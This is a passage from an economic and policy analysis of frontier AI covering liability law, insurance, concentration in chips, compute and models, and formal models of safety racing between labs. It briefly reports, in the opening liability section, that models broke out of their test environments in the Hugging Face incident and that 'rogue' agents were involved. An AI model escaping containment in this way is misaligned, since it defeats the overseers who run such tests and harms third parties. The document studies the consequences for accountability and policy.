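LASST also makes the economic argument in legal form, claiming that "externalizing the harms" of unsafe decisions is an unfair business practice (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). It cites a public letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyberdefence an immediate priority, and argues that the companies creating the danger were asking everybody else to pay for protection. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made the same argument when he sued OpenAI on 16 November, saying that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from the company's "unsafe experiments" (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

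Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and that its conduct is a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares. He wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also asks for $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every proven violation of the state's unfair competition law. The total depends on how the court counts violations. If each of the 80 alleged incidents counted as one violation by each entity, the penalties would come to $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted every person who received a misleading statement, a million recipients would bring the penalties to $5 billion.

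*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press the state appeared to be singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That may be true, and it is a reason to want a rule that covers every lab. If only one developer has to pay for the harm it does to outsiders, rivals that are harder to sue gain an advantage.

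A California law, AB 316, bars defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. A developer can still argue that it did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it, so what managers knew beforehand matters a great deal. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI says it missed several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns that investigators risk strengthening the company's defence if they concentrate on the behaviour of "rogue" agents and neglect the decisions of the people who set up the test.

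At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, alleging among other things that it harms children and gives dangerous medical advice. Those cases mostly concern people who used the product. Congress has considered bills to expand AI developers' liability and to limit it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would let people sue developers under a federal product liability law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also from 2025, would protect developers that publish enough information about their models from some lawsuits over professionals' use of AI.

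### Liability in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation without having bought it and without proving negligence. The directive also lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes one too hard to prove.

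The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, though. Only individuals can claim, not companies, and it doesn't cover data used for professional purposes. It also applies only to products on the market, and the main model in the July incident was an internal prototype. A fraud victim may have trouble claiming too, because the directive compensates injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss.

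The proposed AI Liability Directive would have filled part of this gap. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to help victims who sue under national negligence rules. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement. Victims outside the scope of the product directive must therefore rely on the law of each country, which generally requires them to prove that the company was at fault and that its fault caused the AI's output.

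### What insurers will cover

Insurance could in principle solve Shavell's problem. If the developer worth $20 billion had to insure against the full $100 billion of harm, a premium equal to the expected loss would be $1 billion a year. Taking the precaution would cut the premium by $500 million, so the developer would take it. This works only if the insurer can verify the precaution and pay the claim.

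The developer won't buy such a policy voluntarily, because it expects to lose only $200 million a year without insurance and would have to pay $1 billion to cover losses that would otherwise fall mostly on strangers. Shavell concluded that judgment-proof firms tend to buy too little cover, which is an argument for compulsory insurance.

Insurers are wary of AI as well. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions that let insurers remove harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. One worry is that many customers could suffer the same failure at once. Bengio and colleagues note that a fault in one widely used model can spread to every application built on it. An insurer with 1,000 clients can usually count on their accidents happening at different times, but if all 1,000 use the same faulty model,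 their claims may all arrive in one week.

Some insurers sell cover designed for AI. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured companies against poor performance by AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian firm, began offering AI liability policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. But the cover available to frontier developers seems small compared with the harm these developers could cause. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 0.3% of the damage from a $100 billion accident.

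### Moderate harms

People who favor liability and insurance can reply that most accidents are far smaller than that. If an accident causes a $5 million loss, the developer can afford the damages, the victim has enough at stake to sue, and an insurer can easily pay the claim. The insurer can then charge careless companies higher premiums.

Petrol stations, whose underground tanks sometimes leak into the water supply, provide good evidence that this can work. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied what happened when Michigan closed a state fund that had paid for cleaning up leaks. Station owners had to turn to private insurers, which charged more for riskier tanks. Leaks became more than 20 percent less frequent, which the study equates to over 3,000 avoided leaks in eight years. The price of insurance led owners to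 prevent damage that fell largely on outsiders, even though their customers were only buying petrol.

AI differs from petrol tanks in ways that make this harder to copy. An insurer can check a tank's age, construction and years of records on similar tanks, and a leak in one town doesn't cause a leak in the next. An AI developer may replace its model before the insurer has a single year of claims to study. The comparison is closest where AI accidents are frequent, visible and fairly independent, such as delivery robots knocking people over. Michigan's station owners were also legally responsible for cleaning up their leaks, whereas Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether existing liability law can deal adequately with harm from AI.

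## How concentrated are computing power and AI development?

Customers can leave a careless AI developer only if they have an alternative, and becoming a frontier developer requires a very large number of chips. Their choices therefore depend on the whole supply chain. Companies such as Nvidia design the chips, and manufacturers produce them on machines built by equipment makers. Cloud companies buy the chips and rent out computing time, which developers use to train models. Many other businesses then build products on those models.

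### Chips

The start of the supply chain has the fewest companies. The Dutch firm ASML is the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on chips. If those machines are treated as a separate market, that market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is 10,000. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes several firms in chip design, equipment and manufacturing as near-monopolists in their fields. TSMC in Taiwan makes the majority of the most advanced chips, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). A share of just over half would be enough to put the HHI for that stage above 2,500.

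Accelerators are the chips that do the heavy calculation in training and running AI models. Korinek and Vipra cite a Wells Fargo estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the type of accelerator it sells. That share gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration of at least 9,600 out of a maximum of 10,000, but the estimate leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

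Epoch AI, a research institute, provides a broader count that measures computing capacity in equivalent Nvidia H100 chips. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google's own chips were equivalent to almost 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, about a fifth of the world's AI compute. The index would be 6,800 if Nvidia had made all the rest, but the true figure is lower because Amazon, AMD and Huawei made some of it. Google has also begun to sell its chips to other data-centre operators, as TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* reports, which gives Nvidia's customers another option.

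Nvidia's customers are concentrated too. Four or five of them account for about half of its data-centre revenue, according to company disclosures that Epoch AI collected. A customer that large, especially one that designs its own chips, has bargaining power that a new developer lacks.

### Who owns the computing power and who uses it

The table compares three ways of measuring concentration further down the chain. The cloud shares come from Synergy Research Group, as reported in ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre, AWS perd du terrain* (2026). Synergy counts all revenue from rented computing infrastructure, rented platforms and hosted private clouds, and only about a third of it comes from AI. The ownership shares are based on Epoch AI's estimates, some of them as reported in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026).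 The last column divides up the compute that five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers, based on Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A dash means there is no separate figure.

| Company | Cloud revenue, third quarter of 2026 | AI compute owned, end of 2025 | Compute used by five developers, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 16% | 25% | 26% |
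| Microsoft | 19% | 17% | – |
| Amazon | 26% | 13% | – |
| Meta | – | 11% | 16% |
| Oracle | 4% | 5% | – |
| Alibaba | 4% | – | – |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | 3% | 3% | 10% |
| CoreWeave | 2% | – | – |
| Anthropic | 2% | almost none | 19% |
| OpenAI | – | almost none | 28% |
| **HHI** | 1,340–1,440 | 1,240–1,370 | about 2,200 |

In the first two columns, the lower figure for the index counts only the companies listed, and the higher one assumes that companies the size of Oracle hold the rest. Five companies own 71 percent of the world's AI compute, but both figures are below 1,800, the American threshold for a highly concentrated market, because the largest company has only a quarter.

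AI compute is becoming more concentrated, while cloud services are becoming less so. Epoch AI found that the five companies' share of AI compute rose from 63 percent in early 2024. In cloud services, Amazon lost three percentage points in the year to the third quarter of 2026 and Google gained three, so the three largest providers now add about 1,290 points to the index, down from about 1,410. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Anthropic and SpaceX entered Synergy's top ten for the first time.

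Compute is harder to obtain than these figures suggest, partly because much of it isn't for rent. Meta has no cloud business, and Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division. Only a handful of suppliers can serve a developer that needs several hundred thousand chips, though plenty can serve a hospital that needs a few dozen.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute, although they were among the three largest users in the table. The developers' index of 2,200 would fall if smaller developers were included, and the estimates behind it are rough. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, may have used between 1 million and 2.5 million H100 equivalents, so it could have used more than OpenAI. Together the five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute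 (yet)* (2026). The rest went to smaller developers and to uses such as choosing advertisements for Facebook users.

### Models and applications

Korinek and Vipra report that at the end of 2023, ChatGPT had 39 percent of spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30 percent and Google 7 percent. Those three shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,470. But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, and counting the two companies as one seller raises the index to at least 4,810.

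The market has since divided into a consumer side and a business side. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Google's Gemini and Meta AI had about a billion each, according to Understanding AI. Many people use more than one, so these numbers aren't market shares. If OpenAI has about 60 percent of the consumer market, as Frazier wrote, the index for that market is at least 3,600. Among American businesses that use the payments company Ramp, Anthropic caught up with OpenAI in the first half of 2026, and 45 percent now pay for Anthropic's services.

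Applications are much more numerous. Customers made more than 100,000 custom versions of ChatGPT within a year of OpenAI allowing it. Nobody seems to have defined the market for applications well enough to calculate a concentration index, and it would make little sense to count a travel planner and a legal research tool in the same market. Even with so many applications, some parts of the market are harder to enter. Microsoft and Google build AI into office software that companies already use, so the maker of a rival writing assistant has to persuade those companies to pay for something extra.

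### Why the costs favour large developers

Korinek and Vipra attribute the tendency towards few AI developers to the structure of their costs. Developers spend a great deal to train a model before anyone uses it, much less to adapt it to a particular task, and very little on each further use.

Suppose that a model costs $3 billion a year to develop and $50 a year to run for each user. A developer with 100 million users has an average cost of $80 per user, while one with 10 million has an average cost of $350. The larger company can make a profit by charging $100, a price at which the smaller one would lose $250 per user. Economists call this advantage economies of scale. There are also economies of scope, because a company can use the same model to check computer code, plan holidays and correct letters instead of paying for three models.

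The number of developers that can survive depends on the size of the market relative to the cost of staying at the frontier. Let M be the combined yearly revenue of all developers after the cost of serving users, and F the yearly cost for each developer of staying at the frontier. If they share the market equally, at most M/F developers can cover their costs. If M is $60 billion and F is $10 billion, that limit is six. If F then triples while M doubles, the limit falls to four.

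Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether costs or revenue would grow faster. So far, revenue seems to have kept up. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that OpenAI's spending on compute is tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling. According to Understanding AI, revenue across the AI industry grew 4.2-fold in the year to October 2026. Both measures are crude, since spending on compute includes the cost of serving users, but they give no sign that the market has less room for frontier developers than it had a year ago.

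Serving users has also become a major cost. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to running its products. If each user in the example cost $500 a year instead of $50, the average cost would be $530 for the large developer and $800 for the small one, and the small developer's disadvantage would be much smaller.

The main problem for a new AI company is the cost of computing power. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A newcomer must find a similar sum before it has customers. This barrier to entry protects the companies already in the market.

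### Could one company take the whole market?

A market tips when a small lead grows until one company dominates. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with online platforms, where many companies lost money for years, most gave up, and the survivors earned monopoly profits. They also discuss economies of scale and scope, network effects, data from users, and habit.

Network effects are weak in AI. A social network is little use if your friends aren't on it, but ChatGPT works just as well for somebody whose friends all use Claude. Conversations with users help a developer improve its models, but they aren't the main source of improvement. If each additional conversation improves a model less than the one before, a smaller developer can catch up. Habit matters more, because many people stay with the first assistant they learn to use.

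AI developers also have an advantage that platforms lacked: they can use their best model to help build the next one, so a company that is slightly ahead may work faster and extend its lead. It gains most if it keeps the model to itself, since rivals can use any model on sale for their own research. The lead stops growing if each further advance becomes hard enough to cancel out the extra speed. The strength of this effect is the largest uncertainty in the case for tipping.

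### Signs of fierce competition

The economists Korinek and Vipra published the first version of *Market concentration implications of foundation models* in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. They found a strong tendency towards concentration. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, and the two economists described the market as fiercely competitive.

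They based this partly on a public ranking in which users compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. The chance that model A beats model B is 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)), where Δ is A's lead in points. OpenAI's top model led Google's by 37 points, so users preferred it only about 55 percent of the time. OpenAI had repeatedly released an update soon after a rival took first place. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which showed that a newcomer with enough money could still enter.

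Prices fell quickly as well. OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 percent in less than 20 months, and Korinek and Vipra thought developers' prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Such price competition saves customers money, but it removes the profits that, in Klein and Leffler's account, give a seller a reason to protect its reputation.

More recent evidence shows customers moving between developers. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the start of 2026 to $81 billion in October, and Understanding AI suggests that its growth slowed in the third quarter partly because some customers switched to OpenAI. The cost of compute, however, has stopped falling. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30 percent in 2026 because demand had outgrown supply. Competition between developers can't lower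 that price and may raise it.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that others can run and alter them, add to the pressure. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), they have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026, a slightly larger gap than in October 2025. A closed developer that charges too much for an older model will therefore lose customers to a similar open-weight model.

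This protection is limited because whoever pays to train an open model may stop releasing it once that no longer suits their strategy. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta could afford to give away its Llama models because it earns its money from advertising, and that as a latecomer it had few other ways to attract attention. Running a large open-weight model also takes chips, which most users rent from the same cloud companies.

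### Owning or funding your supplier

Vertical integration means one company owns or controls several stages of supply. Google is the clearest case because it has its own chips, data centres, frontier models, and products used by billions of people.

Integration can lower prices. Suppose a chip maker and a developer are both monopolists with no production costs, and demand falls steadily from 100 customers at a price of zero to none at $100. As separate companies, each adds its own markup and the final price is $75. As one company, they would charge $50 and earn more in total. An integrated company also avoids depending on a supplier that could later raise its prices. But it may harm competition by refusing to supply its rivals, or by supplying them late and on worse terms.

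Investments and long contracts can create similar ties without a merger. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, and its staff published their report in January 2025. Shishene Jing, who worked on the inquiry, writes in ProMarket that Microsoft and Amazon in effect tied their investments to the developers' promises to spend money on the investors' cloud services.

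Smaller cloud companies struggle to compete with such an offer. In a hypothetical case, a large cloud company invests $5 billion in a developer, which agrees to spend $4 billion of it on the investor's cloud. If the service costs $2 billion to provide, the investor gets $5 billion worth of shares at a net cost of $3 billion. A smaller company might offer the same service for $3.5 billion, but the developer can't accept because it needs the investment.

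The FTC staff also warned that these partnerships could make it harder for other developers to obtain computing power and engineers, make it costly to switch clouds, and give the investors confidential information that others lack. The staff didn't conclude that anyone had broken the law. No regulator appears to have published a comparable study since.

Exclusivity has weakened, partly because developers needed more compute than one partner could provide. OpenAI, which once relied on Microsoft alone, now also has contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. According to Jing, OpenAI had threatened Microsoft with a competition complaint over its spending requirements. Each developer now depends less on a single cloud, but nominal rivals have more ties to each other.

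The most striking example is Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, which owns xAI. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of one xAI data centre and part of another for up to $15 billion a year. Jing worries that SpaceX could learn about Anthropic's plans from how it uses the chips, or threaten to reduce the service. SpaceX may also have less reason to compete with Anthropic. Suppose xAI could make $10 million by winning a customer from Anthropic, but Anthropic would otherwise have rented $30 million of computing from SpaceX to serve that customer, earning SpaceX a profit of $12 million. SpaceX would make $2 million more if Anthropic kept the customer. If Anthropic pays a fixed rent, though, losing one customer wouldn't affect SpaceX's rental income until the contract comes up for renewal.

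A shareholding in a rival has a similar effect, because the shareholder bears part of the rival's losses. If winning a customer would earn a company m and cost the rival n, and the company owns a share s of the rival, the customer is worth only m − s · n. If m and n are equal, a 10 percent stake reduces the reward for competing by a tenth. This reduction is modest, and profits from supplying a rival may well matter more. Google benefits from Anthropic's success in both ways, as an investor and as one of its main suppliers.

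Nvidia is in a different position because it sells chips to nearly everyone and has invested in OpenAI, xAI and CoreWeave. When chips are scarce, it could serve those companies first. Jing acknowledges that there is no public evidence that Nvidia does this, but argues that its duty to its shareholders would require it. That seems too strong, because Nvidia also profits from having many customers who bid against each other, and a developer it neglected would have a strong reason to switch to Google's chips.

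Large companies have also absorbed smaller developers without buying them. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid $650 million for a licence to its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra suggest that the rising cost of competing at the frontier played a large part in all three deals.

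### An oligopoly that depends on a few suppliers

The supply of computing power for AI is thus concentrated, while many companies compete to sell applications. Model development is an oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers, though the leading developers still take customers from each other. Businesses can switch models if they are unhappy, but developers have far fewer alternatives to their chip supplier, and their customers' freedom to choose depends on suppliers they never deal with.

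The two largest independent developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, may come to use a larger share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that they used 15 to 20 percent of operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their compute was growing faster than the total. If their share started at 20 percent and their compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, they would have about 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, and Google and Meta will probably expand too. As the leading developers use up the spare capacity, each can grow only as fast as chip makers expand production, unless it outbids other buyers.

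## Do more rivals make each AI developer less careful?

More rivals should make developers more careful about failures that hurt their customers, but may make them less careful about catastrophic risks. If the first company to build a very powerful system earns far more than the second, every developer is tempted to save time on safety, and more rivals may strengthen that temptation. Formal models of this race give different results for the effect of an extra rival.

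### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the argument mathematically. In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

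A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s · e, so the expected gain is ε · s · e/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and the cut makes that victory riskier, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(e · n), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting safety.

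The table gives the chance of disaster for different numbers of teams and amounts of information, using the paper's formulas with µ = 2 and e = 1.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when everybody knows every team's capability. The strongest team then always wins, but the second could overtake it by taking fewer precautions. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, so the winner takes fewer precautions when its lead is narrow. AI developers have some of this information because public rankings compare their models.

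More teams make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others. Armstrong and colleagues treat this as a special case and generally recommend encouraging teams to merge.

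### A toy race between N firms

A simpler race, invented here for illustration, shows how the number of firms can matter even without enmity between them. Each of N firms has one unit of resources and puts x into speed and 1 − x into safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the total speed, and its system is safe with probability 1 − x. It gets the prize only if it wins with a safe system.

If one firm chooses x_i and each of the others chooses x, its expected share of the prize is

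u_i = x_i/(x_i + (N − 1)x) · (1 − x_i)

The firm moves resources into speed until a little more would gain it nothing. Setting the derivative of u_i to zero gives

(N − 1)x · (1 − x_i) = x_i · (x_i + (N − 1)x)

The firms are identical, so in equilibrium x_i equals x. The equation then reduces to (N − 1)(1 − x) = N · x, which gives

x = (N − 1)/(2N − 1)

With N firms, the chance of a safe outcome is 1 − x, or N/(2N − 1). That is 67 percent with two firms, 60 percent with three and 56 percent with five, and it approaches 50 percent as the number of firms grows.

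In the toy model, most of the loss in safety comes from adding a second firm. A firm on its own would put almost everything into safety, because it would win the race at any speed. Once five firms are racing, a merger between two of them improves the odds of a safe outcome by less than two percentage points. The model overstates how careful a single firm would be, though, because it ignores the downsides of delay. A real company without rivals still has investors who want their money back and customers who have to wait for the new system's benefits.

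### Racing for a prize with negative value

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study a fuller model of the same choice. In their model, firms divide resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of them on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

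The model also has a critical number of firms, above which they race so carelessly that a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative. The firms race anyway because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. Wioletta Dziuda gave this explanation in an account of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches.

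An example with invented numbers shows how a firm can rationally stay in a race that leaves every firm worse off. Suppose five firms are racing to build AGI, with a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each would lose 100. If there is no catastrophe, the winner earns 60. Even the winner's expected payoff is 30 minus 50, or −20, so all five would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out alone still expects to lose 50 if the risk stays the same, while staying gives it a one-in-five chance of winning, worth 6 (a fifth of 30). It is better off leaving only if its departure would cut the chance of catastrophe by more than six percentage points.

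Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on risk depends on whether the number of firms is below or above the critical number. Below it, success is worth having and extra resources can make it safer, while above it, extra resources make a catastrophe more likely. Restricting computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few developers. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and progress.

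Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation and several other policies help in some environments. A firm that can convincingly commit to going slowly makes its rivals slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. A public project that puts safety first can have a similar effect on private firms. How far these findings apply today depends on whether the industry is above or below the critical number. That would depend on the size of the prize and the likelihood of disaster, and nobody can measure either with confidence.

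### When a third rival makes the race safer

A year earlier, one of the three had reached almost the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) finds that two competitors are the worst case and that adding more makes them less reckless. His example is the Manhattan Project, where some physicists feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, which would have killed both sides in the war no matter who had built it.

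In Polborn's model, each of N players chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. If any player crosses an unknown threshold, the technology destroys everybody, so the risk depends only on the loosest choice. If no one crosses it, looser restrictions give a player a stronger technology and a better chance of winning.

A player that is stricter than the rest gives up strength without making anyone safer, since the loosest player has already set the risk. In equilibrium all players therefore choose the same level. In a simple version where the risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen, the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

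1/[1 + N²/(N − 1) · (1 + π/N)/(α · π)]

- π is the value of winning to the most eager player, compared with a loss of 1 in a catastrophe.
- α is how decisive an advantage is. With one rival, a system that is 10 percent stronger wins with odds of about 1.3 to 1 if α is 3, and 17 to 1 if α is 30.

With π at 0.1 and α at 3, the formula gives a 6.7 percent chance of catastrophe for two players, 6.1 percent for three and 4.5 percent for five. With α at 30, the chances rise to 42, 39 and 32 percent. So if a small advantage is decisive, even players who value winning at a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe can take a very large risk.

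The toy race and Polborn's model differ in how much a firm suffers from its own carelessness. In both, a firm gains less from becoming 1 percent faster or stronger when it has more rivals. With α at 1, that improvement raises its chance of winning by 0.25 percentage points against one rival and 0.16 points against four. In the toy race, a firm's carelessness matters to it only if it wins. Its chance of winning falls proportionally more than the gain from speed, from a half to a fifth, so the firm becomes less careful. In Polborn's model, a careless firm can kill everybody even if it would have lost the race, so its incentive to avoid disaster hardly weakens as rivals join.

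Polborn's assumption seems to fit AI better if a laboratory can lose control of a model during testing, before anyone has won, while the toy model seems to fit better if the danger comes later, from the winner deploying its system around the world.

Polborn's reassuring result about the number of players also assumes that the most eager player's desire to win stays constant. In practice, a larger field is more likely to include someone who cares unusually strongly about winning. Going from two players to five cuts the risk from 6.7 to 4.5 percent in the first example, but if one of the newcomers has a π of 0.3, the risk rises to 12 percent. Polborn's figures also describe the safest equilibrium. Maximum recklessness is always an equilibrium too, because a player gains nothing by being careful if all the others have abandoned restraint.

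### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, measures the effect of racing in months. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers. Going slower gives safety research more time to catch up, but it also lengthens the period of danger.

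The table shows the main results. The common rule sets one research share for every laboratory, at the level that maximises their joint profits.

| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Months to the end | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Three labs with no reward for being first | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
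| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |

A racing laboratory accepts one more month of delay only if that month reduces the industry's cumulative hazard, the monthly rates of danger added up, by at least

N · r + κ · (N − 1) · π

- N is the number of laboratories.
- r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 percent.
- π is the prize's share of what the industry will be worth, which Gan sets at one half.
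- κ is how much a head start matters. Gan uses 0.075 per month, so that a year's lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

With three laboratories, the first term is 0.75 percent and the second is 7.5 percent, so a month of delay must reduce the hazard by about 8.3 percent for a laboratory to choose it. Under a common rule, the reduction only needs to reach r, which is 0.25 percent. Racing laboratories require a larger reduction because each counts only a third of the hazard its own speed creates, while the other two bear the rest, and because each loses ground to its rivals when it waits.

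The two reasons reinforce each other. Without a reward for being first, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent. If laboratories still raced but took into account all the hazard they created, it would fall to 33 percent. The race therefore accounts for 91 percent of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule if it is removed first, 39 percent if it is removed second, and 65 percent on average. In a milder scenario where three racing laboratories face a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the average is 44 percent.

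Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies from a hypothetical scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that racing laboratories spend half of their compute on capability research, and chose κ to produce that result. The 18-month race is therefore an input to the model, which calculates how strong the competition for first place would have to be to explain it, and how much slower the same laboratories would go under a common rule.

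Some other inputs make the fit impossible. If the period takes less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ makes it sensible for a racing laboratory to spend half of its compute on capability research. The fit also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, because laboratories would then spend more than half of their compute on capability research even if being first earned them nothing. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 percent, though he argues that the risk in a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates.

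The common rule is also drastic, since 0.06 percent of compute is close to a halt. It leaves out what customers lose by waiting almost six years and what people outside the industry would lose in a catastrophe. Limiting the delay to a year removes more than half of the gain.

The number of laboratories has a large effect in these results, partly because of how Gan models new ones. Each new laboratory brings its own compute, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed total among laboratories. The main version of Gan's model also gives each laboratory a smaller share of the industry's hazard as others enter. When he instead fixes the hazard each laboratory creates, laboratories may slow down as more enter, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates because there are more laboratories.

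One cautious laboratory achieves little in the model. If it cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This reduction is 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. Each laboratory in the model chooses one speed and sticks to it, so it can't respond to the others. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, by contrast, a high enough risk of disaster rules out perpetual racing.

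If laboratories published every finding immediately, they would slow down as much as they would under a common rule. No laboratory could get ahead, so none would race to be first. Each laboratory's research would also speed up all the others, so each would bear the full hazard its research added. Actual publication falls well short of this. Publishing a few months late gives a laboratory a head start, companies keep some research to themselves, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

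Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits. He concludes that it won't slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and leaves each company with as much to gain from going faster as before. Audits could still reduce the risk by making companies do more safety work, though Gan doesn't model how effective they would be. If every company had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety instead of 5, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. Companies would offset part of the benefit by raising their research share to 75 percent. A common rule with the same safety spending would bring the risk down to 4 percent.

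### An experiment with human players

In the models, people respond to a race as a calculating firm would. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 338, mostly in pairs, who made 2,888 choices after the first round.

Each player ran a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also gave a higher immediate payoff, whatever the other player did. After five rounds, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending each round, and the company in front when it ended won 100 points. But the winner might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10,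 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

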